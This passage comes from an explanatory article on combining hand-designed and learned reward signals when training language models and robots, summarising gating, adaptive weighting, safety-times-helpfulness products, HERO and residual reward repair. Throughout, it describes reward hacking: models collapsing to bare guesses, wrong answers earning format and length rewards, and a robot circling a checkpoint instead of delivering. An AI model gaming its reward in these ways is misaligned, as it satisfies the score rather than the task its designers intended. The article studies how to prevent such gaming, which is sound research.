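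They tested the gate on language models solving maths problems, using an answer key to judge correctness. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the proportion of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
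| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Paid only if correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The model trained on the equally weighted sum of the rewards wrote only a bare answer of about nine tokens and was right about a fifth of the time. It was still right more often than the untrained model, whose answers averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so many of them were probably cut off. Compared with training on correctness alone, which is a fairer baseline, the gate lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points and made answers 44 per cent shorter.

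Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed, even though this rule gives nothing for brevity alone. This is probably because it also gives nothing for a long correct solution. The untrained model rarely produced a short correct solution, so a bare guess that was right a fifth of the time was an easier way to earn the reward. The gate gives half the reward for a long correct solution, which keeps the model solving problems while it learns to shorten its work.

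A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model didn't help. With a small coefficient, the model still collapsed to short guesses. With a coefficient 100 times as large, it hardly learned anything, and its accuracy on single attempts rose only from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent.

The results were similar for programming. When Qwen3-4B earned one reward for passing all the tests and another for finishing within 60 milliseconds, the equal sum gave a pass@4 of 0.350, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone and 0.595 for the gate. Two further experiments used auxiliary rewards that nobody would want, one for negative answers to maths problems and one for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The equal sum caused even worse collapses in these experiments, but their auxiliary rewards were faulty, so the brevity and 60-millisecond experiments are better evidence that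 sound rewards can crowd each other out.

How much the gate helps depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for brevity, the gated model answered 62.7 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 76.6 per cent when trained on correctness alone. The equal sum avoided collapse in that case, staying above 55 per cent. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the equal sum of correctness and negative answers matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4 per cent.

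The gate also doesn't prevent short wrong answers. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, they made up about 7 per cent of all answers after training on correctness alone and 39 per cent with the gate. Most seem to have replaced long wrong answers, since accuracy fell only from 31 to 28 per cent. But a reader may find a bare wrong number harder to check than a wrong solution that shows its working.

Every reward in these experiments was computed by a rule, using an answer key, a set of tests, a token count, the sign of a number or a timer. None came from a preference model, so the collapse has not been shown for rewards learned from people. The theorem's assumptions also fit learned rewards less well, because a preference model gives graded scores and no single behaviour is certain to earn the top score.

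### Choosing which reward to trust

A gate requires someone to decide which reward is the anchor. Li and colleagues propose choosing it by a test rather than by the designer's opinion. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the reward whose copy moved least. They then discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

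The measure is the KL divergence per token, calculated on text that the trained copy writes. A shortcut is often something the original model almost never did, so text from the original would be little help in measuring how unusual the shortcut is. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 per token for the copy trained on brevity and 1.01 for the one trained on correctness. The test picked correctness in every experiment.

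The test selects the reward whose best behaviour was already most likely under the initial policy, which need not be the reward people should trust. In the two-reward model, a policy that ends up always taking an action with initial probability $p$ has moved by $-\ln p$. Suppose the courier robot initially loops round a checkpoint on 20 per cent of trips and drives into the pond on 5 per cent. Training on the designed reward alone leads to the loop and moves the policy by 1.6, while training on the learned reward alone leads to the pond and moves it by 3.0. The test would therefore make the designed reward the anchor, although the loop never delivers the parcel.

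Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. Their method also assumes that one reward deserves priority. A designer who already knows that correctness is the main task can make it the anchor without running the test.

### Raising the weight of the reward that lags

Another approach still sums the rewards but changes their weights during training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equal weights for accuracy, correct format and length control. Accuracy began to collapse between steps 35 and 40, falling from 0.258 to 0.090. The total reward still rose from 1.445 to 1.973, because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

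In this scheme, a wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2 points, while a correct answer with neither earns 1. Once such wrong answers dominate, accuracy is hard to recover because fewer groups contain a correct answer to reinforce. If every problem were equally hard, the share of groups of eight with no correct answer would rise from 9 per cent at an accuracy of 0.258 to 47 per cent at 0.090.

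Yuan and colleagues therefore recalculate the weights as training proceeds. For each reward $i$, they track a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With their default settings, the priority of a reward is

$$U_i = s\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)s(-5\Delta_i), \qquad s(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the running averages. The first factor is large for a reward that lags behind the others, the second for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and the third for one that is falling or failing to improve. The weights are proportional to these priorities and average 1.

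Suppose the accuracy reward averages 0.2, the format and length rewards each average 0.95, and these averages aren't changing. If we treat all three as yes-or-no rewards, the formula gives accuracy a weight of 2.78 and the others 0.11 each. A correct answer with the wrong format and length then earns 2.78, while a wrong answer with the right format and length earns 0.22.

The table shows average scores on three maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

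| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy doubled | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Fixed equal weights made the model less accurate than before training. Adaptive weights raised accuracy above the starting level but scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length than the fixed weights did. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so some answers reached the token limit before the model closed the required tags, and lost both the format and length rewards. The plain average of the three scores is higher for the fixed weights, at 75.4 against 66.8, so the adaptive weights are better only if accuracy matters much more than format and length.

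Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other two conditions helped less. A wrong answer that met both of those conditions then earned the same reward as a correct answer that met neither.

The size of the failure also depended on the training algorithm. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, which compares an answer's reward with a learned prediction rather than a group's average. Fixed equal weights gave an accuracy of 54.3, close to the untrained model's 55.9, and adaptive weights gave 57.8. On a different base model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights under GRPO raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 with almost no loss in format or length. A fixed sum therefore does not always cause the severe collapse seen in Qwen3-4B under GRPO.

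The maths experiments used only rule-based rewards, but a second set of experiments used automatic evaluators to score the correctness and citations of long answers. Adaptive weights improved both scores for Qwen3-4B, raising correctness from 38.4 to 43.7 and citation quality from 63.7 to 74.6.

Only a third set of experiments used a learned reward model, ArmoRM, which scored answers to open-ended questions separately for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training Qwen3-4B with fixed equal weights raised the average of these scores from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 79.5. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small difference to the strong correlation between the scores, which tend to improve together. They also used ArmoRM for the evaluation, so the gain may not reflect what people would prefer. The experiment did not show one learned score crowding out another.

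Adaptive weights remove the need to name a main task, but they rest on the assumption that a lagging reward deserves more weight. That assumption would be wrong for Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of problems correctly and gives a negative answer to 5 per cent, about the proportion whose correct answer is negative. If both averages were steady, the formula would give the reward for negative answers about 21 times the weight of correctness. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

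### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Safety training for chatbots often requires one objective to take priority, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for dangerous instructions. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards added safety scores to a helpfulness reward. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI describes a reward used in training GPT-5 that multiplies the two:

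$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ is a safety score. Reward models produce both scores, which range from 0 to 1. An answer that seriously violates the safety policy has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A borderline answer loses part of its reward.

The helpfulness score covers more than doing what the user asked. A refusal can also score well if it explains itself and offers useful alternatives. Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous in full detail, and the reward models give these scores:

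| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Both the product and the sum rank the guidance first. But if someone tripled the scale of the helpfulness score, the sum would rank the full instructions first, with 3.0 against 2.8 for the guidance. Every product would also triple, so their order wouldn't change and the full instructions would still score 0. A designer who multiplies the scores therefore doesn't have to find a weight that makes safety outweigh helpfulness.

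If both scores could only be 0 or 1, multiplying them would reward the model only when both conditions were met. That rule led to bare guesses in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment. Credit for constructive refusals makes this failure less likely, because almost every request has some answer that is both safe and fairly helpful. OpenAI also trained the model on examples of direct answers, partial answers and refusals with alternatives before reinforcement learning, so it could already produce them.

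Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared a new model trained this way with one trained in when to refuse, keeping the architecture and the other training data the same. Three to five people rated the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 per cent. The proportion of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model.

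An automated evaluation on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave mostly similar results. Safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on clearly malicious ones, although it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point on malicious requests, where the older model had simply refused. These experiments compare two complete training methods, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

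A mistake in the safety score can teach the model being trained to avoid questions it should answer, even when the helpfulness score is right. Suppose a harmless chemistry question has a direct answer with a helpfulness of 0.9, but the safety model wrongly gives such answers 0 about 40 per cent of the time. The direct answer then earns 0.54 on average, less than a redirection worth 0.6. If every answer in a group gets a safety score of 0, they all earn 0 and the model cannot learn which was the most useful.

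In the opposite mistake, a dangerous answer receives the full helpfulness reward. If the safety model misses a harmful detail and the helpfulness model rewards completeness, adding more such details can raise the reward. A graded safety score makes both mistakes less severe, since a doubtful answer can score 0.5 and keep half its helpfulness reward.

### Finer scores within a checker's verdict

A gate can also let the learned reward rank answers without overriding the hand-written rule. HERO, a method from Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, does this for maths. It combines a program that checks the final answer with a reward model that scores the whole solution. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that the checker and the reward model have opposite weaknesses. They tested several checkers and a reward model on 750 answers to 250 problems chosen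 for having answers that are hard to check.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

If a gate rewarded only the answers that the strictest checker approves, nine out of ten correct answers would get no reward. But the reward model, at its most lenient threshold, accepts nearly half of the wrong answers.

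HERO divides each group of answers into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each part. If $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in that part to 1 for the highest, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts the answer} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it rejects the answer} \end{cases}$$

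Accepted answers get rewards between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$, and rejected ones get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one if $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more.

Suppose that $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ and the checker accepts two answers with reward-model scores of 2 and 4. It rejects a wrong answer with a score of 1 and a correct answer with a score of 5, perhaps because the correct answer lists its solutions in a different order. Leaving aside the factor for the prompt, the accepted answers earn 0.9 and 1.1, the wrong answer earns −0.1, and the correct but rejected answer earns 0.1. The rejection keeps the correct answer below the accepted ones, but the learned reward still puts it above the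 wrong answer.

This protection depends on the rest of the group. If the correct answer were the only one rejected, its score would be both the lowest and the highest among the rejected answers, so $u$ would be 0 and the answer would earn −0.1 however good it was. If the checker rejected the whole group, the reward model's scores alone would determine which answers were reinforced. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a narrow range of rewards would not limit the reward model's influence. Relying on the reward model helps when the checker has missed correct answers, but it can also reinforce a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

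Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two rewards made training unstable. They compared HERO with training on either reward alone, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base after initial training on examples. The starting model scored 48.2 on tests with easy-to-check answers and 47.1 on tests with hard-to-check answers.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
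| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, but its lead was smallest when it trained on hard-to-check problems, where the checker misses the most correct answers. Training on those problems with the checker alone left the model slightly worse on easy-to-check tests than it was before training. A weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, benefited more from HERO in that setting, scoring 41.0 on the easy-to-check tests, compared with 35.4 with the reward model alone and 34.6 with the checker alone. On the hard-to-check tests, a language model judged one answer per problem, so small differences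 are less certain.

The finer scores were most useful among rejected answers. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues gave all accepted answers the same reward and graded only the rejected ones. This raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy-to-check tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. Using a reward model about ten times as large made little difference.

HERO's learned reward comes from AceMath-7B-RM, a model specialised in maths. Tao and colleagues note that developers train most such models on problems with checkable answers, so these results are better evidence about partial credit in maths than about people's preferences. Where people disagree about what makes a good answer, no checker can guarantee that the answers it accepts should rank above those it rejects.

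### When the gate is wrong

In the courier example, a small error in a gate can change the result. Suppose the robot receives its designed reward only on trips with a learned reward above 0, and otherwise receives 0. The table also shows the results of adding 4 to every learned value, or subtracting 4. Comparisons between whole trips cannot rule out either change.

| Route | True objective | Gate as fitted | Learned values + 4 | Learned values − 4 |
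|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pavement | 10 | **6** | 6 | **0** |
| B, lawn | 4 | 0 | 8 | **0** |
| C, checkpoint loop | 0 | 0 | **12** | **0** |
| D, pond | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With the learned values as fitted, the gate works because it blocks the lawn and the loop, and the designed reward already penalises the pond. If the learned values are 4 points higher, every route passes and the robot goes back to circling the checkpoint. If they are 4 points lower, the gate wrongly blocks the pavement too, so the robot has no reason to choose it over the lawn or the loop.

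The gate is more robust the other way round, when the robot receives its learned reward only on trips with a designed reward above 0. The reward is then 3 for the pavement, −3 for the lawn, and 0 for the loop and the pond. Adding any positive constant to the learned values, or subtracting less than 3, leaves the pavement on top. If someone subtracts 4, however, the reward falls to −1 for the pavement and −4 for the loop but stays at 0 for the pond, because the gate withholds the learned reward there. The robot then drives into the pond. A gate meant to block bad behaviour therefore has to give a blocked trip a lower reward than any acceptable trip receives.

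HARMO, another hybrid method, switches the source of the reward by prompt type. If such a switch misclassifies a prompt, training scores every answer in the group by the wrong standard, whereas if a safety model or a checker misjudges a single answer, the others can still provide a useful comparison. Suppose a system sends arithmetic to a checker and open questions to a preference model, and it classes "Explain to a child why 7 × 8 is 56" as arithmetic. Every answer that ends in 56 gets the full reward, and the model learns nothing about which explanation a child could follow. If the system instead sends a calculation to the preference model, a fluent wrong answer may score higher than a terse correct one.

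## Learning a correction to the designed reward

A weighted sum or a gate takes both rewards as they are and limits how much each can affect the agent. A designer can instead repair the designed reward by adding a correction term, $g$, that a computer fits to people's comparisons:

$$R(s,a) = r_{\text{designed}}(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

The designed reward plus a correction $g$ has the same form as a weighted sum with a weight of 1, but $g$ is fitted differently. In a weighted sum, the learned reward has to account for people's choices on its own, and the designer adds it to the designed reward afterwards. A correction is fitted with the designed reward already in the Bradley-Terry formula, so it has to account only for what the designed reward gets wrong. The formula uses the return $r_{\text{designed}}(\tau) + g(\tau)$, where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory $\tau$. With enough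 comparisons, the difference between two trajectories' corrections approaches the true difference in their returns minus the designed difference. If the designed difference is already right, the two corrections are equal.

Learning a correction to the designed reward avoids counting the same feature twice. In the playground example, an equally weighted sum of the designed and learned rewards counted the detour's extra minutes twice, so the robot went past the children. A correction fitted to the same judgements subtracts 5 points for disturbing the children and nothing for the extra minutes, which the designed reward already counts, so the robot takes the detour.

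In the four-route example, the result still depends on which behaviour people compare. People value the pavement 6 points above the lawn, but the designed reward puts the lawn 2 points ahead, so the pavement's correction must be 8 points higher than the lawn's. Many pairs of corrections satisfy this, and the smallest, measured by the sum of squares, is +4 for the pavement and −4 for the lawn. The table uses an assumed correction of zero for any route nobody has compared.

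| Route | True objective | Designed reward | After comparing A with B | After also comparing A with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pavement | 10 | 6 | 10 | **14** |
| B, lawn | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| C, checkpoint loop | 0 | **12** | **12** | 4 |
| D, pond | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

After the first set of comparisons, the corrected rewards for the pavement and the lawn equal their true values, but the robot still circles the checkpoint. Comparing the pavement with the loop adds a second requirement. The pavement's true value is 10 points higher than the loop's, but its designed reward is 6 points lower, so its correction must be 16 points higher. The smallest corrections that meet both requirements are +8 for the pavement, 0 for the lawn and −8 for the loop. All three routes then score 4 points above their true values, which doesn't change their order, and the robot takes the pavement.

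A real neural network would not leave the pond's correction at exactly zero. It might give the pond part of the pavement's +8 correction, since the two look alike on camera. But the designed reward gives the pond −10, so the pond would need a correction of more than 24 points to score higher than the pavement. Where the designed reward is right, it leaves a wide margin for such errors.

### Residual reward models for robots

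Cao and colleagues call their version a residual reward model. The correction is a neural network whose inputs are the robot's situation, its action and the value of the designed reward:

$$R(s,a) = r_{\text{designed}}(s,a) + g\big(s,a,r_{\text{designed}}(s,a)\big)$$

They justify the formula with a Bayesian argument. Before seeing any comparisons, suppose we believe that the true reward is probably close to the designed one, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread of standard deviation $\sigma$ around it. The most probable reward after seeing the comparisons is then the one that minimises

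$$\text{misfit to the comparisons} + \frac{g^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A small $\sigma$ means confidence in the designer and a heavy penalty on large corrections. The corrections in the courier table also come from preferring small squares. In the experiments, however, Cao and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a function that keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at every step. Within that range, a large correction is penalized no more than a small one.

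The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In four, a robot arm had to press a button, sweep an object into a hole, open a door or unlock one. Two involved walking, and two repeated arm tasks with camera images in place of object positions. A program used the task reward to label pairs of short clips. The designed reward was a short hand-written formula, code written by GPT-5, or a function inferred from demonstrations. With all three, the corrected reward outperformed PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons.

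On the button and door-unlocking tasks, agents trained on a designed reward alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, while agents that also had the correction learned from the comparisons reached 100 per cent. On the image tasks, the designed reward alone led to almost no successes because it could use only the arm's own position and the starting layout. The correction added the missing information about the goal, and the agents solved both tasks.

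Cao and colleagues also reversed the hand-written formula, so that it rewarded the arm for moving away from the object. An agent trained on the reversed formula alone learned nothing useful, but the corrected version still reached 100 per cent on the button task. For example, suppose the reversed formula gives a reward of $d$, where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Adding a correction of $1 - 2d$, which stays between −1 and 1, gives a total of $1 - d$, which rewards approaching. The network can find this correction easily because the designed reward is one of its inputs, and a formula that is consistently wrong is still informative. On the door-unlocking task, however, the agent with the reversed formula and the correction learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no formula.

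GPT-5's code had a subtler fault of this kind. For one walking task, it added a reward for speed to rewards for posture and height, so a robot could collect half of the maximum reward by standing still at the right height. The correction had to cancel the reward for standing still before the robot could learn to walk. Agents trained with this code took longer to learn to walk than agents trained with a formula that only penalised a tilted torso, although GPT-5's code gave the best results on the arm tasks.

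Another way to use an existing reward is to keep training it on the comparisons. Cao and colleagues tried this on the button task with a reward inferred from demonstrations, and success levelled off at 20 per cent. When they froze the same reward and added a learned correction, success reached 100 per cent. They traced the failure to the change of training objective, after which the updates to the reward network shrank to almost zero.

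### Mistaken labels and human volunteers

The designed reward also limits the harm from bad labels. Cao and colleagues simulated two kinds of labelling error on the button task. In the first, a program sampled each label using the Bradley-Terry formula, so most errors were on pairs that were nearly equal. In the second, it flipped labels at a fixed rate, even when the right answer was obvious. The table gives success rates in per cent.

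| Training reward | Errors mostly on close pairs | 10% of labels flipped | 15% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known task reward, no labels | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Comparisons only | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written formula plus correction | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 code plus correction | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Reward from demonstrations plus correction | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The first column comes from a different learning method and a shorter training run than the other two, so results can be compared fairly only within a column. In each column, learning a correction did far better than learning from preference comparisons alone. The protection also weakened quickly as more labels were flipped. With the hand-written formula, raising the share of flipped labels from 10 to 15 per cent cut the success rate by more than half.

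The correction also needed fewer labels. When Cao and colleagues cut the budget from 5,000 comparisons to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, while agents with the formula or the GPT-5 code stayed at 85 per cent or above. On the physical arm, the correction's advantage was much smaller for pushing a block than for picking one up. After 800,000 training steps, the arm succeeded in 95 per cent of pushing trials with the corrected reward and 90 per cent with PEBBLE.

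The five volunteers in the window-opening trial could see each clip's total reward, but they seem to have used their own judgement. Cao and colleagues show a pair in which the clip with the higher total looked clumsy, and report that most volunteers preferred the other clip in cases like this. But the trial measured how often the trained arm opened the window, not whether it moved in the way the volunteers liked.

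### What a bounded correction cannot repair

A correction of at most 1 point per step cannot undo a much larger error. Suppose the courier acts once a minute and its designer set each checkpoint at 40 points instead of 4. The twelve-minute loop would score 240 − 12 = 228 and the six-minute pavement route 120 − 6 = 114. The correction can take at most 12 points off the loop and add at most 6 to the pavement route, so the loop still scores higher, 216 to 120.

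To prevent this, Cao and colleagues divide the designed reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation whenever that estimate exceeds 1. On both routes, half of the minutes score 39 and half score −1, which gives a standard deviation of 20. Dividing by 20 reduces the loop's total to 11.4 and the pavement's to 5.7, so the correction can now put the pavement ahead. But it also shrinks the −10 for the pond to −0.5, so the designed reward gives much less protection where it is right. The designed rewards in the experiments were so small that the rule left them unchanged, so the results do not show how well the rule works.

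The rule can also fail when an error is large but rare. A reward that is zero on most steps but wrongly gives 100 points on one step in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore barely changes the reward, and the correction can remove only 1 of the 100 points. The estimated standard deviation would rise only after the agent started collecting the 100 points more often.

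Allowing larger corrections would fix these cases, but it would also let mistaken labels distort the reward more. Raising the limit also doesn't help if the correction network lacks the information it needs. For example, if people object to the courier crossing wet grass but not dry grass, the network can't learn to penalize only wet grass unless its input indicates whether the grass is wet.

### Choosing which behaviour to compare

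Even an unlimited correction would not have stopped the courier from circling after people compared only the pavement with the lawn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, to choose comparisons that expose such errors. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the designed reward alone.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy.
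3. Ask people which trajectory they prefer in each pair, with one from each policy.
4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

Training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the current reward overrates, and people compare that behaviour with the reference policy's. Suppose the courier's reference policy takes the pavement on one trip in ten and the lawn on the rest. In the first round, the trained robot circles the checkpoint. People prefer both reference routes, so the loop's value falls below theirs and the lawn, at 8 points, becomes the highest-valued route. In the second round, people compare the lawn with the pavement. The lawn's value falls, and the robot takes the pavement. The reference policy's true return averages only 4.6, but the policy trained on the corrected reward earns 10.

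The reference policy still has to include something better than the behaviour it is meant to expose. If it always crossed the lawn, the first round would remove the loop, and after that people would only be comparing one lawn crossing with another. If it always drove into the pond, people would prefer the loop, which the designed reward already ranks above the pond, so the robot would go on circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which the method improves on the reference policy but never finds the best option. They also construct a choice among $n$ options where one well-chosen comparison finds the error, while random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average.

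A residual reward model, used as a baseline in the tomato-watering task, performed poorly. For comparison, it used the pairs of trajectories from the current policy on which three copies of the correction network disagreed most. The first policy headed for the sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered, so its trajectories differed mainly in how many of the three tomatoes along the way the agent had watered. The comparisons raised the reward for those three squares, which made the agent even less likely to visit the other tomatoes. Each new round of comparisons therefore came from the same corner of the grid.

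Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that residual reward models did well on the robot tasks because the designed rewards led to real progress. An arm that reaches for a block will sometimes also move it, which gives people clips they can prefer. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the reversed formula, which drove the arm away from its goal, still led to success.

Timing may explain the difference. The arm's reward model received 50 new comparisons every 5,000 steps, starting while the arm was still moving more or less at random. By 50,000 steps, the reward model with the reversed formula ranked nearly all pairs correctly. In the tomato task, each policy trained for 100 rounds of updates before the next comparisons were collected, and by then it had probably settled on the sprinkler. Neither paper tests this explanation. The baseline also used a different learning algorithm from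 the original and compared whole trajectories instead of 50-step clips.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried adding two established exploration techniques, which look for the most uncertain comparisons, to a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. Reward repair still did better in the early rounds in every task except traffic. The researchers suggest that in a task such as insulin dosing, most unfamiliar treatments are harmful, so comparing two of them reveals little about what good treatment looks like.

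Learning the reward from scratch also failed in a way that a designed reward can prevent. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned function rewarded the agent for standing on any square with a tomato, because the preferred trajectories had always visited more of those squares. The agent therefore went to one tomato and stayed there.

### Lowering the reward for worse behaviour

When the designed reward ranks two trajectories wrongly, a correction can raise the better one or lower the worse one. The comparison itself does not favour either. Reward repair is set up to lower the worse one, using a training loss with three terms:

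$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

$D^+$ contains the pairs that the original designed reward ranks as people do, and $D^-$ contains the others. The first term is the usual loss for fitting the comparisons. The second penalizes any correction to a pair that the designed reward already ranks correctly. The third penalizes changes to the reward of the preferred trajectory in a wrongly ranked pair, so lowering the other trajectory's reward fixes the ranking with the smallest penalty.

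When the courier's pavement route is compared with the lawn and the loop, the three-part loss leaves the pavement at 6 and lowers the lawn to 0 and the loop to −4. The gaps are the same as before, but the scores are lower overall, which matters for routes nobody has tried. Suppose there is also a cycle path with a designed return of 7. Under the smallest correction, the pavement scores 14, so the robot has no reason to try the path. Under the three-part loss, the path's 7 is higher than the pavement's 6, so the robot takes the path next and people can judge the result. If they dislike it, the following round lowers its value too.

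The tomato task showed the same effect. The reference policy watered only three of the tomatoes. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the ordinary loss, the correction raised the reward for the squares on that policy's path, and the agent copied the policy without exploring the rest of the grid.

The second term assumes that if the designed reward ranks a pair correctly, its values are also right, which is doubtful. The courier's designed reward correctly puts the lawn above the pond but still gives the lawn too many points. A comparison between those two would make the lawn's value harder to lower later. The third term has a related weakness when the designed reward is too low for good behaviour, as in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore weaken both penalties as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, by setting $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 10 divided by the number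 of pairs in $D^+$. The comparisons can then raise rewards as well as lower them.

### Results of reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared reward repair with five other methods on the lockdown, insulin, traffic and tomato tasks. One kept the designed reward and limited how far the policy could move from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a limit and one without. The other two fitted a residual correction, also with and without a limit. Within the number of preference comparisons tested, reward repair matched or beat all five on every task. After two rounds, it was level with learning from scratch on traffic and clearly ahead on the other three tasks. Its advantage over every baseline was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic.

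The repaired policies also outperformed the reference policies, which were modest, on all four tasks. The insulin reference imitated a few demonstrations by a standard controller, and the lockdown reference imitated real governments. Reward repair still matched or beat the baselines with an untrained network as the reference policy. An untrained network may behave in varied enough ways to provide some useful contrasts, unlike a reference that always drives into the pond.

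Both the three-part loss and the choice of comparisons contributed. Replacing the three-part loss with the ordinary one made returns lower and less stable on every task. The residual baselines were still less efficient than reward repair when given the three-part loss, except on the traffic task, where the choice of comparisons seems to have mattered less.

The method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives, but still a large number. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic, 361 for tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns. The method compares every recording from one policy with every recording from the other, so a round of the lockdown task involves only 158 recordings, 79 from each policy. A person could settle all 6,241 pairs by ranking these recordings from best to worst, but this would still be demanding because each recording covers 192 days of policy.

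Nobody has tested this method with human labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a program label every pair using the known true reward, and each result averages only three random seeds. They also chose the settings for fitting rewards, such as the learning rate and network size, using trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. They did this for all the methods that learn from comparisons, so it does not necessarily favour their own, but a designer working on a real task would not have such a policy.

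A repaired reward may also fail if an agent optimises it harder than agents did during the repair. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies for longer, performance held up or improved on the traffic and lockdown tasks but eventually declined on the insulin task. The repair had corrected the errors that shorter training exposed, and longer training probably exposed others.

The theory only partly covers the tested method. Two of its theorems limit regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But these theorems assume that returns are a weighted sum of known features, and that the method sometimes drops the reference policy and compares the two plausible policies that would be most informative. Finding those two policies is impractical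 when the reward is a neural network, so the tested version always uses the reference policy, and these theorems do not apply to it.

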